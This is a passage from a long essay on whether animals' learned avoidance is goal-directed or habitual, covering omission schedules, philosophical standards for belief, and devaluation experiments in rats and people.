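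To test for the desire, an experimenter can change the value of the outcome, as in a revaluation test. To test for the belief, the experimenter can change what the response causes. One severe way to do this is an omission schedule, in which a response cancels a reward that would otherwise have come. It is a mirror image of avoidance, where a response cancels a harm. Heyes and Dickinson's argument from such schedules can be set out like this:

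1. An animal approaches food intentionally only if it believes that approaching will get it the food, and wants the food.
2. If approaching now loses it the food, a rational animal that learns this should give up the belief and stop approaching.
3. So an animal that has plenty of experience of the new arrangement and still approaches is not acting on that belief.
4. Some animals do keep approaching.
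5. Their approach is therefore not intentional.

### Chicks that had to walk away from food

*An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) shows how badly an animal can do when walking towards food moves it further away. Hershberger put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a long, narrow alley with a familiar food cup. Light sensors tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If one of them walked ten centimetres towards the cup, the cup moved 20 centimetres away, and the gap grew by ten. To eat, the chick had to walk away from the cup and let it catch up. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking towards it for longer than usual.

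In half of each group, everything the chick could see moved with the cup, while in the other half only the cup moved. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days and up to a minute per trial. The percentages of trials on which the chicks reached the food were:

| | Everything moved | Only the cup moved |
|---|---|---|
| Cup moved twice as far as the chick | 22% | 35% |
| Cup moved half as far as the chick | 94% | 99% |

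On the last day, Hershberger also turned the tracking off. Chicks that had been failing when everything moved with the cup now reached the food on 97% of trials, and those that had been failing when only the cup moved reached it on 100%. They were therefore neither too weak nor too frightened to get to the cup.

When only the cup moved, nearly every chick learned at some point to walk to shiny tape that marked where the cup would meet the chick. But as these chicks improved, they began to turn towards the cup too early and chased it away again, and each chick's performance declined. One chick in the other group did much better by hardly looking at the cup. It sidestepped along the wall until it faced the tape, then lowered its head to eat, and it succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It might have known what sidestepping achieved, or food might simply have strengthened a sequence of steps.

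Another chick in the same setup tried to avoid the cup, which had hit it several times and made it afraid. The cup followed and overtook it, so fleeing was as useless as approaching was for the other chicks.

Hershberger explained his results differently from Heyes and Dickinson. He thought that a chick intends to see the cup get larger, and that its legs automatically move to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. In the reversed alley, this correction makes the difference grow, so the chick runs after the cup. On this view, the chick has a goal and lacks only the ability to choose its movements. Heyes and Dickinson hold that a chick isn't acting intentionally unless it acts on knowledge of what its movements achieve. The experiment can't show whether the chick intends to see the cup get larger or simply tends to run towards food, since either would make it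 chase the cup.

### Allen and Bekoff's objection and the pigeon

Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff replied that the chicks might have kept approaching the cup because they still believed this would get them food. The chicks got food on about 30% of trials, which could be enough to sustain the belief. The objection is reasonable, and Hershberger's paper gives it some support, since chicks that chased the cup sometimes snatched a beakful of food as it moved away.

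Heyes and Dickinson answered with the example of a pigeon. A small visual signal had reliably come before food, and the pigeon had come to peck at it. The experimenters then put the bird on an omission schedule, in which pecking at the signal cancelled the food. At first it pecked on every trial and got no food. The signal therefore stopped predicting food, and the bird gradually stopped pecking. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

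Occasional success can't explain this pattern. If the pigeon believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, the food the bird got by holding back started it pecking again. Pavlovian learning explains this easily, because the signal triggers pecking whenever it has recently come before food, regardless of what pecking does.

But the simplest Pavlovian rule does not quite reproduce the bird's behaviour. Suppose the signal's strength starts at 1, halves after a trial without food, and moves halfway back to 1 after a trial with food. If the bird pecks whenever the strength is at least 0.4, it pecks at 1 and 0.5, holds back at 0.25, pecks at about 0.63, holds back at about 0.31, and then keeps alternating from trial to trial. The real cycles were much longer, so something must have delayed the switches between pecking and holding back.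 For example, the strength needed to restart pecking may have been higher than the strength needed to keep it going.

The pigeon stops responding when its response cancels food, and starts again when food returns. Similarly, the honey bees that learned to leave at a cue for shock began to stay when leaving cancelled the shock. If they started leaving again after a few more shocks, that would be the same cycle in avoidance, and good evidence that a Pavlovian link controls their leaving.

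A model-free learner would pass an omission schedule. After enough trials, it would store a low value for pecking and a high one for holding back, and it would hold back without knowing what either action leads to. So the pigeon's failure is evidence against both a belief and a learned preference based on consequences, but success would not have shown a belief. Distinguishing a habit from a goal-directed action also requires a test of the outcome's value. *Animal emotion* adds that many responses may be partly Pavlovian and partly instrumental, which makes a clear result harder to get.

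### What no single experiment can show

Allen and Bekoff also raised a more general objection, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, that nobody can test a belief by itself, because changing another assumption can always explain away a failed prediction. For example, the pigeon might believe that pecking works only when the signal is "switched on", and treat free food as a sign that the signal is on.

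Heyes and Dickinson accepted that no single test is decisive, and gave an example of a misleading one. An experimenter might make hungry rats thirsty and expect them to change how hard they work for sugar water. If they didn't, the experimenter might conclude that they had no desire for it. But Dickinson and Dawson had found that the switch to thirst affects rats only if they have previously consumed sugar water and food pellets while thirsty, because otherwise they don't know what sugar water is worth to a thirsty animal.

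Heyes and Dickinson worried about the opposite mistake. People explain behaviour by beliefs and desires so naturally that they are tempted to do so even with sunflowers turning to the light. Positing a hidden belief, goal or fear can rescue any failed explanation, so they asked their critics to say when such an explanation would be wrong. This seems fair, since someone who thinks that the pigeon had a belief about the signal being switched on should be able to say what the pigeon would do without that belief.

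Allen and Bekoff also complained that the tests ignore how animals evolved and live. In nature, food doesn't retreat from chicks at twice their speed. Hershberger cites studies of similar failures in people, whose movements ran out of control when researchers reversed the feedback from them, although he notes that these movements were reflexive. Nobody concludes that these people had no beliefs, so a chick's failure might show that its movements are hard to retrain rather than that it has no idea where they lead.

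Heyes and Dickinson replied that natural conditions are the worst place to tell a reflex from a reasoned action. Evolution makes behaviour suit an animal's usual surroundings, so both look equally sensible there. An observer can tell them apart only when the usual connection between action and result changes. Bekoff and Allen (1997), in *Cognitive Ethology*, object to Heyes's earlier suggestion that an ethologist interested in animal minds should "hang up his field glasses" and become a cognitive psychologist. They think careful observation and experiment in the field can also provide evidence. The two positions are compatible, since an experimenter could change an action's result in the field as well as in a laboratory.

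Finally, Allen and Bekoff argued that mental states with content might affect behaviour without any practical reasoning. A bird might have a "search image" of its prey, or a bee a map of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson granted that such states could have non-rational effects, but asked how anyone could tell these effects from those of states that represent nothing. If the thought of shock triggers a rat's crossing through a learned link, the rat represents the harm, but it would fail Heyes and Dickinson's test because it doesn't cross in light of what crossing achieves. That is the right result for a test of goals, but it makes their test too strict as a test for representation of any kind.

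### Thought that needs language

Donald Davidson's standard for belief excludes rats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* outlines several of his arguments. One is that a belief presents its object in a particular way. John may believe that Margaret Thatcher was deposed without believing that Britain's first female prime minister was deposed, if he doesn't know that they are the same person. It is hard to say what would settle whether a rat expects a shock, an electric current, or just something bad. Davidson also thought that having one belief requires having many others, since nobody can believe that a cat is in a tree without other beliefs about cats and trees.

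Davidson's main argument, from *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), is that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief. It has to understand that what it believes could be false. He held that only creatures that interpret one another's speech can understand this.

Allen is not persuaded by the worry about wording. Our word "squirrel" has associations that mean nothing to a dog, such as being related to rats, but carefully comparing what dogs and people can tell apart would let us describe the dog's belief without them. Experiments that change the value of one kind of harm but not another could likewise show whether a rat expects a specific harm or just something bad.

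Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, answers Davidson more directly. She agrees that an agent's reasons must be coherent and that the agent must be able to make mistakes, but she argues that animals can meet these conditions in limited contexts, on what she calls "islands of practical rationality". A rat might know what crossing does in this box but be unable to use that knowledge anywhere else. It could also learn that crossing no longer works and change its behavior without thinking "I was wrong". Davidson would say that this is not belief, but this is enough for the rat to act because of what it expects to follow.

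### Four cases

The table applies each standard to four cases. The last is a rat with model-based control.

| Standard | Thermostat | Rat run by a stimulus-response link | Learner with stored values only | Rat that consults what its actions lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: attributing a goal predicts behaviour well | Barely | Yes, while conditions stay as in training | Yes, with much the same limit | Yes, over the widest range |
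| Millikan: a state can describe and direct at once | Only with a purpose its designer gave it | Represents danger and directs crossing, but not clearly towards safety | Much the same | Yes, and can represent facts and goals separately |
| Dretske: learning gives a state control because of what it indicates | No | Yes for danger; wants relief only in that relief rewards it | Much the same | Yes |
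| Shea: relations to the world explain success | Represents temperature at most | Represents danger | Represents how good or bad things have been | Represents what each action leads to |
| McFarland: an explicit goal directs behaviour | Arguably yes | No | No | Yes |
| Heyes and Dickinson: a belief and a desire interact rationally | No | No | No | Yes |
| Davidson: thought needs language | No | No | No | No |

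Much of the disagreement in the second column is about the word "represent". Everyone could agree that the tone produces a state in this rat, that the state makes it cross, that past shocks gave the state this power, and that nothing in the rat records what crossing does. Millikan would still say the rat represents something that guides it, and Heyes and Dickinson would still say it has no belief about crossing, so no further experiment on the rat would settle this disagreement.

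Whether a real rat belongs in the second column or the fourth is an empirical question, and the two kinds of rat should behave differently when the shock loses its value. Whether animals trade activities off too continually for lasting goals to control them, as McFarland thought, is also empirical. Davidson's claim is only partly so. Experiments can tell us something about what a creature without language can understand about its own errors, but they can't settle whether we should call anything less "belief".

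A question about a word can still have better and worse answers. Allen compares the study of mental content to the early study of gold. Chemists first identified samples by colour, density and hardness, and comparing those samples eventually led them to atomic structure. If they had treated those properties as the definition of gold, they would have prejudged what they were trying to find out. Allen suggests using philosophers' standards for mental content as starting points that research can revise.

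For learned avoidance, a useful standard should separate mechanisms that represent a response's outcome from mechanisms that don't. Heyes and Dickinson's standard does this, and so does Shea's if we ask whether the animal represents what its response leads to. The extreme standards settle the question too easily. If any predictable, useful response shows a goal, then almost all learned avoidance requires one. A standard that requires language has the opposite problem, because a single rat that learns to cross would prove that avoidance doesn't require a goal.

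### Goals everywhere, or almost nowhere

One objection to the looser standards is that too many things would count as having goals. Sunflowers turn towards light, and mimosa leaves fold when touched. We could predict both behaviours by saying that the sunflower wants light and the mimosa wants to protect itself.

Dennett can answer as he did about the lectern, that the desire adds nothing to the prediction. Bennett's *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* offers a stricter rule, roughly that we should credit an animal with a belief only if nothing simpler explains the whole range of its behaviour. If a rat crosses only when it hears one tone, a link from that tone to crossing explains everything. Suppose instead that it crosses at a tone, a light or the sight of another rat being shocked, and uses a new door when the old one is shut. These situations might have little in common except that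 each gives the rat evidence that a shock is coming and that it can get away. A belief and a desire would then provide a single explanation for behaviour that would otherwise require a long list of links.

This rule excludes the sunflower and the mimosa, but the simplest explanation may still be wrong. A belief explains the rat's behavior more simply than a long list of links does, which is a reason to try that explanation first. The rat's brain need not be simple, though, and may contain the list anyway.

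The opposite objection is that strict standards exclude much of people's goal-directed behavior. Davidson's standard excludes a baby who reaches for a toy before learning to talk. Even adults often act without thinking about why. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Stephen Butterfill gives the example of people who see the last bus about to leave and start running. Afterwards they may not know whether they hoped to reach the bus in time or hoped that the driver would see them and wait. They were clearly trying to catch the bus, so a standard that required awareness of one's reasons would wrongly exclude them.

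Heyes and Dickinson's standard doesn't require awareness, so the runners meet it. They would stop if they saw that the bus was going to the depot, which shows that they were running because of what running might get them. The standard excludes Condillac's geometer, who steps round obstacles out of habit while thinking about a problem. This seems right, at least for the individual steps, though he may still have a goal in crossing Paris.

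As an example of irrational action, Butterfill imagines Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom has a purpose, but his action doesn't follow rationally from what he believes and wants. Butterfill uses the case against theories that explain action by its function, since Tom's knowledge that his plan won't work can't be one of the conditions for its success. The case also counts against the view that having a goal requires a rational link between belief and desire.

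We can at least ask Tom what he was trying to do. A rat that acted irrationally on a goal would look just like a rat without one, unless brain recordings showed that it was representing the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson's requirement is therefore better understood as a rule about behavioural evidence. If an animal passes, we have good reason to think it has a goal, but an animal that fails may still have one and pursue it badly.

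## Whether avoidance changes when the harm or the safety is revalued

A rat that crosses the box to prevent a shock should cross less once it no longer minds the shock. A revaluation test checks this. The experimenter trains a response, changes the value of its outcome outside the task, and then lets the animal respond again before it has met the revalued outcome in the task. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard form of the test with rats working for food.

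### Food that makes a rat ill

In a 1981 study, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. During the same sessions, the rats also got a different kind of pellet whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then removed the lever and gave some rats lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate the pellets they had worked for. They gave it to the other rats after they ate the free pellets. When the experimenters put the lever back but gave no pellets, the rats that had become ill after eating the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

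All the rats had felt ill and had come to dislike a food they associated with the box. General sickness or a dislike of the box would therefore have affected both groups. The difference between the groups makes sense if the rats knew which food they got by pressing and no longer wanted it.

The test has to take place in extinction, with no pellets. If pressing still produced food, a rat with only a stimulus-response link would press, taste something that now disgusted it, and press less afterwards, because under Thorndike's law of effect the bad taste would weaken the link. Within a few minutes, it would behave just like a rat that had known from the start what pressing would bring. Without pellets, the rats can differ only because of what they learned earlier. However, all the rats gradually stop pressing, so the beginning of the test is the most informative part.

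Adams reported in 1982 that practice could remove the effect of devaluing a reward. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after the food had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. Researchers have since used devaluation tests to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits.

### What the outcome of avoidance is

The outcome of pressing a lever for food is obvious, but a rat that crosses when it hears a warning tone cancels the shock, ends the tone, and may also produce a safety signal. Macdonald and colleagues treated the end of the tone as the safety signal because their mice got no separate one. Experimenters can devalue food by making a rat ill after it eats, but they can't do this with the absence of a shock. The two practical options are to change how bad the shock is, or to add a distinct safety signal during training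 and later change how good that signal is.

A drawback of changing the shock is that this can also change how much the cue frightens the animal, as two experiments by Robert Rescorla showed. In 1973 he taught rats to fear a cue that came before a loud noise, then played the noise by itself until they were used to it. The cue frightened them less afterwards, although they hadn't met it in the meantime. In 1974 he paired a cue with a mild shock, then gave the rats stronger shocks without the cue, and the cue frightened them more afterwards.

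These results are good evidence that rats represent the harm they fear. A cue linked directly to freezing would have kept its old effect, because nothing had happened to the cue. But the results also make revaluing the shock an ambiguous test of avoidance. A milder shock should make the tone less frightening, so a rat would cross less whether it crosses to prevent the shock or only because fear triggers crossing.

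Extinction also works differently in avoidance. A rat working for food notices at once when the food stops, but a rat avoiding shock can notice that the shock has stopped only when it fails to respond. A drop in avoidance late in a test could therefore reflect new learning during the test rather than the earlier revaluation.

### Shocks and safety signals under morphine

Anushka Fernando and her colleagues in Cambridge revalued both outcomes, using nearly the same task each time. Male rats pressed a lever to avoid shocks that came without a warning signal. In the final version, shocks were due after an average of two minutes, and a press before or during a shock cancelled it. Each press also produced five seconds of a tone or white noise, during which no shock came. The rats took about a month to reach this stage.

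In the experiments on the shock, the rats received shocks with no lever in the chamber. Some received them under morphine, which dulls pain, while others got the morphine and the shocks on separate occasions. Later, with neither drug nor shocks, the rats that had been shocked under morphine pressed the lever less than the others. Amphetamine had the same effect, and so did an opioid infused into either of two brain regions. Pressing therefore depended on how bad the shock had been when the rats last felt it.

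Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014), in *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, then turned to the signal, first checking that rats would work for it. Seven rats could avoid shock equally well with either of two levers, but only one lever produced the signal. On average, they pressed that lever more often. After the signal moved to the other lever, their preference tended to move with it, but the difference between the levers was not significant. In a later session without shocks, they still preferred the lever that produced the signal.

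The researchers tried to raise the signal's value by playing it to rats under morphine. Morphine makes pleasant tastes more pleasant, so they expected rats to value the signal more after hearing it under the drug. Over four days, the paired group heard the signal 15 times in each of two morphine sessions, with no lever and no shock, and spent two other sessions in silence after a saline injection. The unpaired group had the same injections and heard the signal just as often, but after saline.

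In a test without the drug, 17 rats could press to produce the signal, though no shocks were due. The paired group pressed more (*p* < 0.01). This shows that the signal had become a better reward, but a better reward would also strengthen a habit as soon as the rats heard the signal again. A further experiment with 14 rats therefore left the signal out for the first ten minutes, and the two groups pressed at similar rates during that time. Once presses produced the signal again, the paired group pressed more.

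Fernando and colleagues concluded that the signal strengthens a habit. A rat that was pressing to get the signal should have pressed more from the start, because it already had reason to want the signal more. The return of the signal also served as a check that the morphine had worked, which makes the experiment much better than one that found no change.

The experiment was still small. The reported statistics imply that the researchers analysed only 11 of the 14 rats, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference in the first ten minutes. Also, every press in training had produced the signal, but presses in the test did not. A rat that pressed for the signal would soon have discovered this and had less reason to press, however much it valued the signal. Averaging over ten minutes could therefore have hidden a difference in the first minute or two.

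Fear could explain the result for the shock. In another experiment, Fernando and colleagues trained rats with shocks due after an average of 15 seconds, about one minute or about two minutes. The longer the average time, the less the rats pressed. The researchers suggested that rats press because they fear the chamber, and that rarer shocks make it less frightening. A less painful shock could do the same. In that case, the rats' pressing depended on a representation of the harm, but they need not have known that pressing prevented it.

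### A safety tone that comes to predict shock

In a February 2024 preprint, *Devaluation of response-produced safety signals reveals circuits for goal-directed versus habitual avoidance*, Robert Sears, Christopher Cain and their colleagues tested the opposite change, devaluing the safety signal. Their rats learned to cross a two-compartment box during a white noise that lasted up to 15 seconds. Crossing ended the noise, cancelled the shock and produced a five-second tone, the safety signal. The rats had 30 trials a day for either five days (150 trials) or 20 days (600 trials). The researchers excluded rats that were still avoiding less than 70% of shocks at the fifth session.

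The next day, in a different box, rats in the devalued group heard 40 tones, each ending with a shock. A comparison group got the same number of tones and shocks, but at separate times. These rats froze between tones, when shocks could come at any moment, and stopped freezing whenever the tone sounded, so they clearly still took it as a sign of safety. Another comparison group had learned to cross with darkness in place of the tone, and then received tones paired with shock. If fear of the tone upset rats in general, this group should also have crossed less.

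Back in the original box, all the rats heard the warning noise 15 times. Crossing now had no effect, and there was no tone or shock. Among male rats trained for five days, those in the devalued group crossed much less than either comparison group, took longer when they did cross, and froze more. The difference was largest in the first block of trials, as expected if the rats were drawing on what they already knew. Among males trained for 20 days, pairing the tone with shock made no difference to crossing, even though the tone frightened them wherever the researchers tested it.

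Sears and colleagues infer that moderately trained male rats cross in order to reach safety, and that crossing becomes a habit with practice. The effect was specific to rats trained with the tone, which is strong evidence that they had stored some connection between the task and the tone. But there are two reasons to be careful about what that connection was.

Pairing the tone with shock removed its value as a safety signal and also made it a threat. A rat that had crossed only to prevent shock, but had learned that the tone followed, would then have a new reason to stay where it was, because crossing would produce a tone that predicted shock. This rat would still be goal-directed, but the tone would never have been its goal. So the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that the rats crossed mainly for the safety signal.

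The result might also have come from fear alone. The tone had followed the warning noise on most training trials, so the noise could have reminded the rats of the tone, which they now associated with shock. The extra fear would have made them freeze instead of crossing. The rats trained with darkness don't rule this out, because the tone had never followed the noise for them. The overtrained males are harder to explain this way, because they had heard the noise and the tone together far more often, yet they kept crossing. Perhaps fear disrupts a well-practised response less easily, but that would need separate evidence.

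### Two regions of the striatum

Sears and colleagues also tested which brain regions the two kinds of avoidance depend on. They gave neurons in the dorsal striatum, the upper part of a structure that helps select actions, an artificial receptor that let a drug quieten them. After five days of training, quietening the posterior dorsomedial striatum, the rear of the inner part, made male rats cross less and freeze more, while quietening the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part, had no effect. After 20 days, quietening the dorsomedial region no longer had an effect.

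The most informative result came from quietening the dorsolateral striatum after 20 days. This left crossing unchanged in rats for which the tone was still safe, but reduced it in rats for which the tone now meant shock. Sears and colleagues explain this with two systems that work in parallel. When the habit system in the dorsolateral striatum is quietened, the goal-directed system takes over. The goal-directed system also favours crossing when the tone is still safe, but not when it means shock, so crossing falls only in the second group.

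This helps to interpret why overtrained males kept crossing after the tone had lost its value. Their persistence alone doesn't show whether their new fear of the tone carried over to the task. But rats with the same training and devaluation crossed less when the dorsolateral striatum was silenced, so the fear had carried over. Something in the dorsolateral striatum had kept it from affecting what the overtrained males did.

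The drug made some male rats squint, breathe heavily and move less for ten to 20 minutes after the injection. This happened even in some rats without the artificial receptor. These side effects probably don't explain the results, since the drug didn't change crossing in several of the other groups.

### Female rats and free safety

Female rats learned to avoid as well as males did, but pairing the tone with shock after five or 20 days of training did not reduce their crossing. The tests of fear suggest that the females learned the tone was dangerous in the box where it was paired with shock, but still treated it as safe elsewhere. After 20 days of training, females in the devalued group froze during 53% of the tone in that box, but only 5% in the avoidance box and 9% in an open field. This explanation is simpler than supposing that females form habits sooner, or that they cross for some other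 outcome, such as the absence of the shock itself.

Sears and colleagues tried to get round this by pairing the tone with shock in the avoidance box itself. Avoidance then collapsed in all the females, including those for which the tone stayed safe. Using 20 pairings instead of 40 gave nearly the same result. When they also shut the door between the compartments during the pairings, the females avoided more in the later test, but the groups still didn't differ. These females feared the tone only when the door was shut, as it had been during the pairings. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether females cross to get the tone, because it still meant safety to them when they had a chance to cross.

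Contingency degradation avoids this problem because it leaves the signal's value alone. The experimenter gives the outcome whether or not the animal responds, so responding no longer makes much difference to whether the animal gets it. Sears and colleagues used a task without a warning, in which shocks came every five seconds unless the rat crossed. Crossing produced a safety signal and delayed the next shock by 30 seconds. Once the rats had learned this, some also received safety signals without crossing, each with its 30 seconds of safety. Males given these extra signals crossed about half as often as males without them, while receiving about as many shocks. Females also crossed less, in experiments by different researchers at two institutions.

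Sears and colleagues take this as evidence that both sexes use safety signals as goals, but it's weaker evidence than the devaluation result in males. A safety signal tends to suppress avoidance while it lasts. Rescorla's dogs jumped more slowly during the signal, and Fernando and colleagues' rats pressed more during the five safe seconds when the signal was missing. Rats that get extra safety signals spend more of the session safe, and more of it hearing a sound that suppresses avoidance, so they might cross less even if they did not know that crossing produced the signal.

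### Why the two laboratories could disagree

Fernando and colleagues concluded that a safety signal only strengthens a habit, while Sears and colleagues concluded that it can be a goal. Their procedures differed in almost every respect:

| | Fernando and colleagues | Sears and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pressing a lever, with no warning | Crossing a box during a warning noise |
| Training | About a month | Five days or 20 days |
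| What happened to the safety signal | It sounded 30 times under morphine, to make it more attractive | It came with shock 40 times, to make it frightening |
| Test without the signal | Ten minutes at the lever | 15 warning noises |
| Change in male rats | None | Less crossing after five days, none after 20 |

The simplest explanation for the laboratories' apparently conflicting results is the amount of training. Fernando's rats trained for about a month, so they resemble Sears's overtrained males, which also ignored the change in the signal. Fernando and colleagues suggested that rats with less training might have been goal-directed.

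But the rats in the shock experiments had trained on the same schedule, and they still pressed less after feeling the shock under morphine. If a month of training had turned pressing into a habit, the shock's value should not have mattered. Fernando and colleagues suggest that pressing was a habit with respect to the signal and goal-directed with respect to the shock. That is possible, since a rat could know that pressing prevents shock without knowing that it produces a sound. Pressing may instead have been entirely a habit, driven by fear that the milder shock reduced.

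Sears and colleagues explain the shock result differently. A signal that means "no shock" is worth less if the shock is mild, so making the shock milder might reduce avoidance by making safety less valuable. This doesn't fit Fernando's results well. If changing the signal's value didn't affect pressing while the signal was absent, the milder shock can't have reduced pressing by making the signal less valuable. More convincingly, Sears and colleagues say that none of the experiments that devalued a shock or another harm had shown a drop in avoidance from the very beginning of the test, when responding depends most clearly on memory.

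The strength of the revaluation may also have mattered. Learning that a sound now precedes shock is a large change, while hearing it 30 times under morphine may have made it only slightly more attractive. Giving Fernando's morphine treatment to rats after only a few days of lever training, then examining their first few presses, would show whether the amount of training explains the difference.

### Disconnected electrodes

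Revaluation is easier with people, because an experimenter can remove a harm and tell them so. In a task that Claire Gillan and colleagues introduced in 2014, one signal warned of a shock to the left wrist and another warned of a shock to the right. Pressing the correct pedal of two cancelled the shock. After training, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Someone acting to avoid shock should then stop responding to the signal for that wrist and keep responding to the other.

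Gillan and colleagues compared people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who feel driven to repeat thoughts or actions, with healthy volunteers. After three trials with each signal, the groups did equally well. After another 30, the people with the disorder pressed more often than the volunteers to prevent a shock that could no longer come. Avoidance seemed to become a habit with practice, and to do so faster in people with compulsions.

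de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the same shift in healthy people. In one experiment, 36 students had two trials with each signal and 38 had 33. When the researchers disconnected one wrist, responses for it fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the wrist still connected. Longer training did not make people significantly less selective. In another experiment with 72 people, an unpleasant noise to one ear replaced the shock, and the researchers removed one earphone. Responses for that ear fell by 79%. The 24 people who had 96 trials with each signal over two days adjusted no worse than those who had four.

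These were two of five failures that de Wit and colleagues reported together. The other three used rewards, and two of those repeated the only published experiment in which more practice had made people less sensitive to an outcome's value. A small effect of training on avoidance remains possible. The shock experiment gave only weak statistical evidence against such an effect. In the noise experiment, the comparison across all three groups came close to significance (*p* = 0.062), but the differences did not follow the amount of practice.

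Patterson, Craske and Knowlton (2019) used much more training in *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, giving 189 students either 40 or 200 trials with each signal. The longer training again had no detectable effect. On average, students responded on about 19% of trials with the signal for the missing earphone and 91% of trials with the other signal. Those who reported more stress in childhood were more likely to respond to the signal for the missing earphone, as were those in a further experiment with 112 students.

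Practice may matter less in these experiments than in rats partly because the researchers told people the rules. Participants knew from the start which pedal or key cancelled which harm, whereas Sears's rats had to discover what crossing did. The researchers also told participants that they no longer needed to respond to one of the signals. Probably few of them forgot this within a few minutes, however often they had pressed.

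### People who keep responding

Averages can hide differences between people. In the online experiment in *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, 237 of the 443 participants completely stopped responding to the cue for the sound that was no longer unpleasant. The other 206 responded at least once. So the average level of responding did not come from everyone being partly habitual. Patterson and colleagues found that, among the students who still responded to the signal for the missing earphone, some did so only a few times and others did so on most trials.

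This result doesn't show that nearly half of people avoid by habit, because a single press was enough to put someone among the 206. The researchers also reduced the sound to 15% of its full volume rather than removing it. Participants rated the quieter scream or scraping noise as less unpleasant, but some may still have preferred silence, and pressing a key took almost no effort. In Gillan's task, by contrast, the disconnected electrode couldn't deliver any shock.

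Some evidence suggests that the persistence was more than caution. It was unrelated to how unpleasant people found the sounds or how well they knew which cue went with which sound. People who persisted more reported stronger urges to respond and more difficulty holding back, although both correlations were modest (0.28 and 0.17). Responding despite trying not to resembles habit. But everyone received the same training, so the experiment can't show that practice produced the urge.

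Even clear persistence might come from weak goal-directed control rather than a strong habit. If two people have equally strong links from the cue to the key, but one is worse at recalling that the sound is now harmless, that person will press more and appear to have a stronger habit. De Wit and colleagues think this may explain the persistence of people with compulsions, since practice did not produce the same pattern in healthy people.

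*Costly habitual avoidance is reduced by concurrent goal-directed approach* used a better test for habit, giving people a reason to do something else. Participants first learned to avoid an unpleasant outcome by making simple responses to colours that filled the screen. Once the outcome was no longer unpleasant, they could earn money by responding to pictures of objects shown on top of the same colours. The colours no longer mattered, but the correct response to a picture was sometimes the old avoidance response and sometimes a different one. If people do worse when the old response conflicts with the correct one, they lose money, so caution or politeness towards the experimenter is a poor explanation.

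All of these tasks changed the value of the harm, but the value of a safety signal could also be changed in people. In several experiments reported in *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans*, people avoided more when doing so produced a trained safety signal than when it produced a new signal of a different colour and shape. There was no difference when the new signal resembled the trained one. Making the trained signal unpleasant outside the avoidance task, and then testing avoidance without presenting the signal, would show whether people had been responding in order to see it.

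### When nothing changes

An animal that keeps responding after a revaluation may be acting out of habit, or the revaluation may not have worked. Dickinson and Dawson found that thirst changed how rats worked for sugar water only if the rats had already drunk it while thirsty, so an experimenter could easily mistake a failed revaluation for a habit.

An experimenter who tested only rats without that experience might have concluded that they were acting from habit. Sears and colleagues could have made the same mistake about their females if they had not measured fear of the tone in each box. A null result is therefore convincing only if the experimenter also shows that the outcome has its new value in the place and condition of the test. Fernando and colleagues showed this by bringing the signal back, and Sears and colleagues showed it for the overtrained males by testing their fear of the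 tone in the avoidance box.

Drugs raise the same problem, because Fernando's rats felt the shock under morphine but were tested without it. They might have learned only that the shock is mild under morphine, much as a rat learns what sugar water is worth when it is thirsty. In that case they should have kept pressing in the test, which would have looked like a habit. They pressed less, so what they learned under morphine carried over to the test without it.

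### When responding changes

If avoidance changes before the animal meets the outcome again, a representation of the outcome must have affected the avoidance. A stimulus-response link alone can't produce this change, and neither can a stored value that nothing has updated. The male rats in both laboratories therefore had more than the traces in Descartes's dog or the stored values in the actor-critic. But the representation could have affected their avoidance through fear, without the rats knowing what their response achieved. The standard that Heyes and Dickinson proposed requires both that knowledge and a desire.

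Gillan's task doesn't settle this either, although it involves two shocks and two responses, because each shock had its own warning signal. When the left electrode is disconnected, the left signal should stop making people expect a shock. If that expectation triggered the response, they would stop pressing the left pedal. People can tell us what the pedals do, and everyone in de Wit's experiments could. Rats can't, so an experiment with rats has to separate knowing what a response does from responding because a shock is expected.

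In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to make two responses in the same box, each for a different food, and then made one of the foods unpleasant. The rats cut back mainly on the response that had produced that food. Because both responses were trained in the same box, a general loss of appetite or interest could not explain the difference.

In an avoidance experiment, a rat could hear a single warning and prevent the shock by either pressing a lever, which would produce a tone, or pulling a chain, which would produce a click. The experimenter would then use morphine to make one sound more attractive, as Fernando and colleagues did, and test the rat without either sound. If fear drives both responses, the rat has no reason to favour either. If it knows which response produces which sound, it should favour the one whose sound has become more attractive. None of the avoidance experiments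 described here combined two responses with two different safety signals, though Fernando's choice between two levers came close.

Success in that experiment would not show how the rat uses its knowledge, because the rat could use it in several ways and still change its behaviour when the outcome's value changed. It might think of pressing and then of the tone, or the thought of the tone might call up pressing, as in the theories that de Wit and Dickinson discuss. In free-operant avoidance, it might track how its rate of pressing varies with the rate of shock, as Perez and Dickinson propose.

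## How little nervous system learned avoidance needs

The revaluation tests suggest that some rats represent an outcome when they avoid. One way to investigate whether all avoidance requires this is to remove most of the nervous system. In *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects* (1962), Horridge described hanging up headless cockroaches and locusts so that one leg received regular shocks while the foot was below a certain height. The insects received many shocks at first, but over about half an hour they raised the leg for longer and longer and received fewer.

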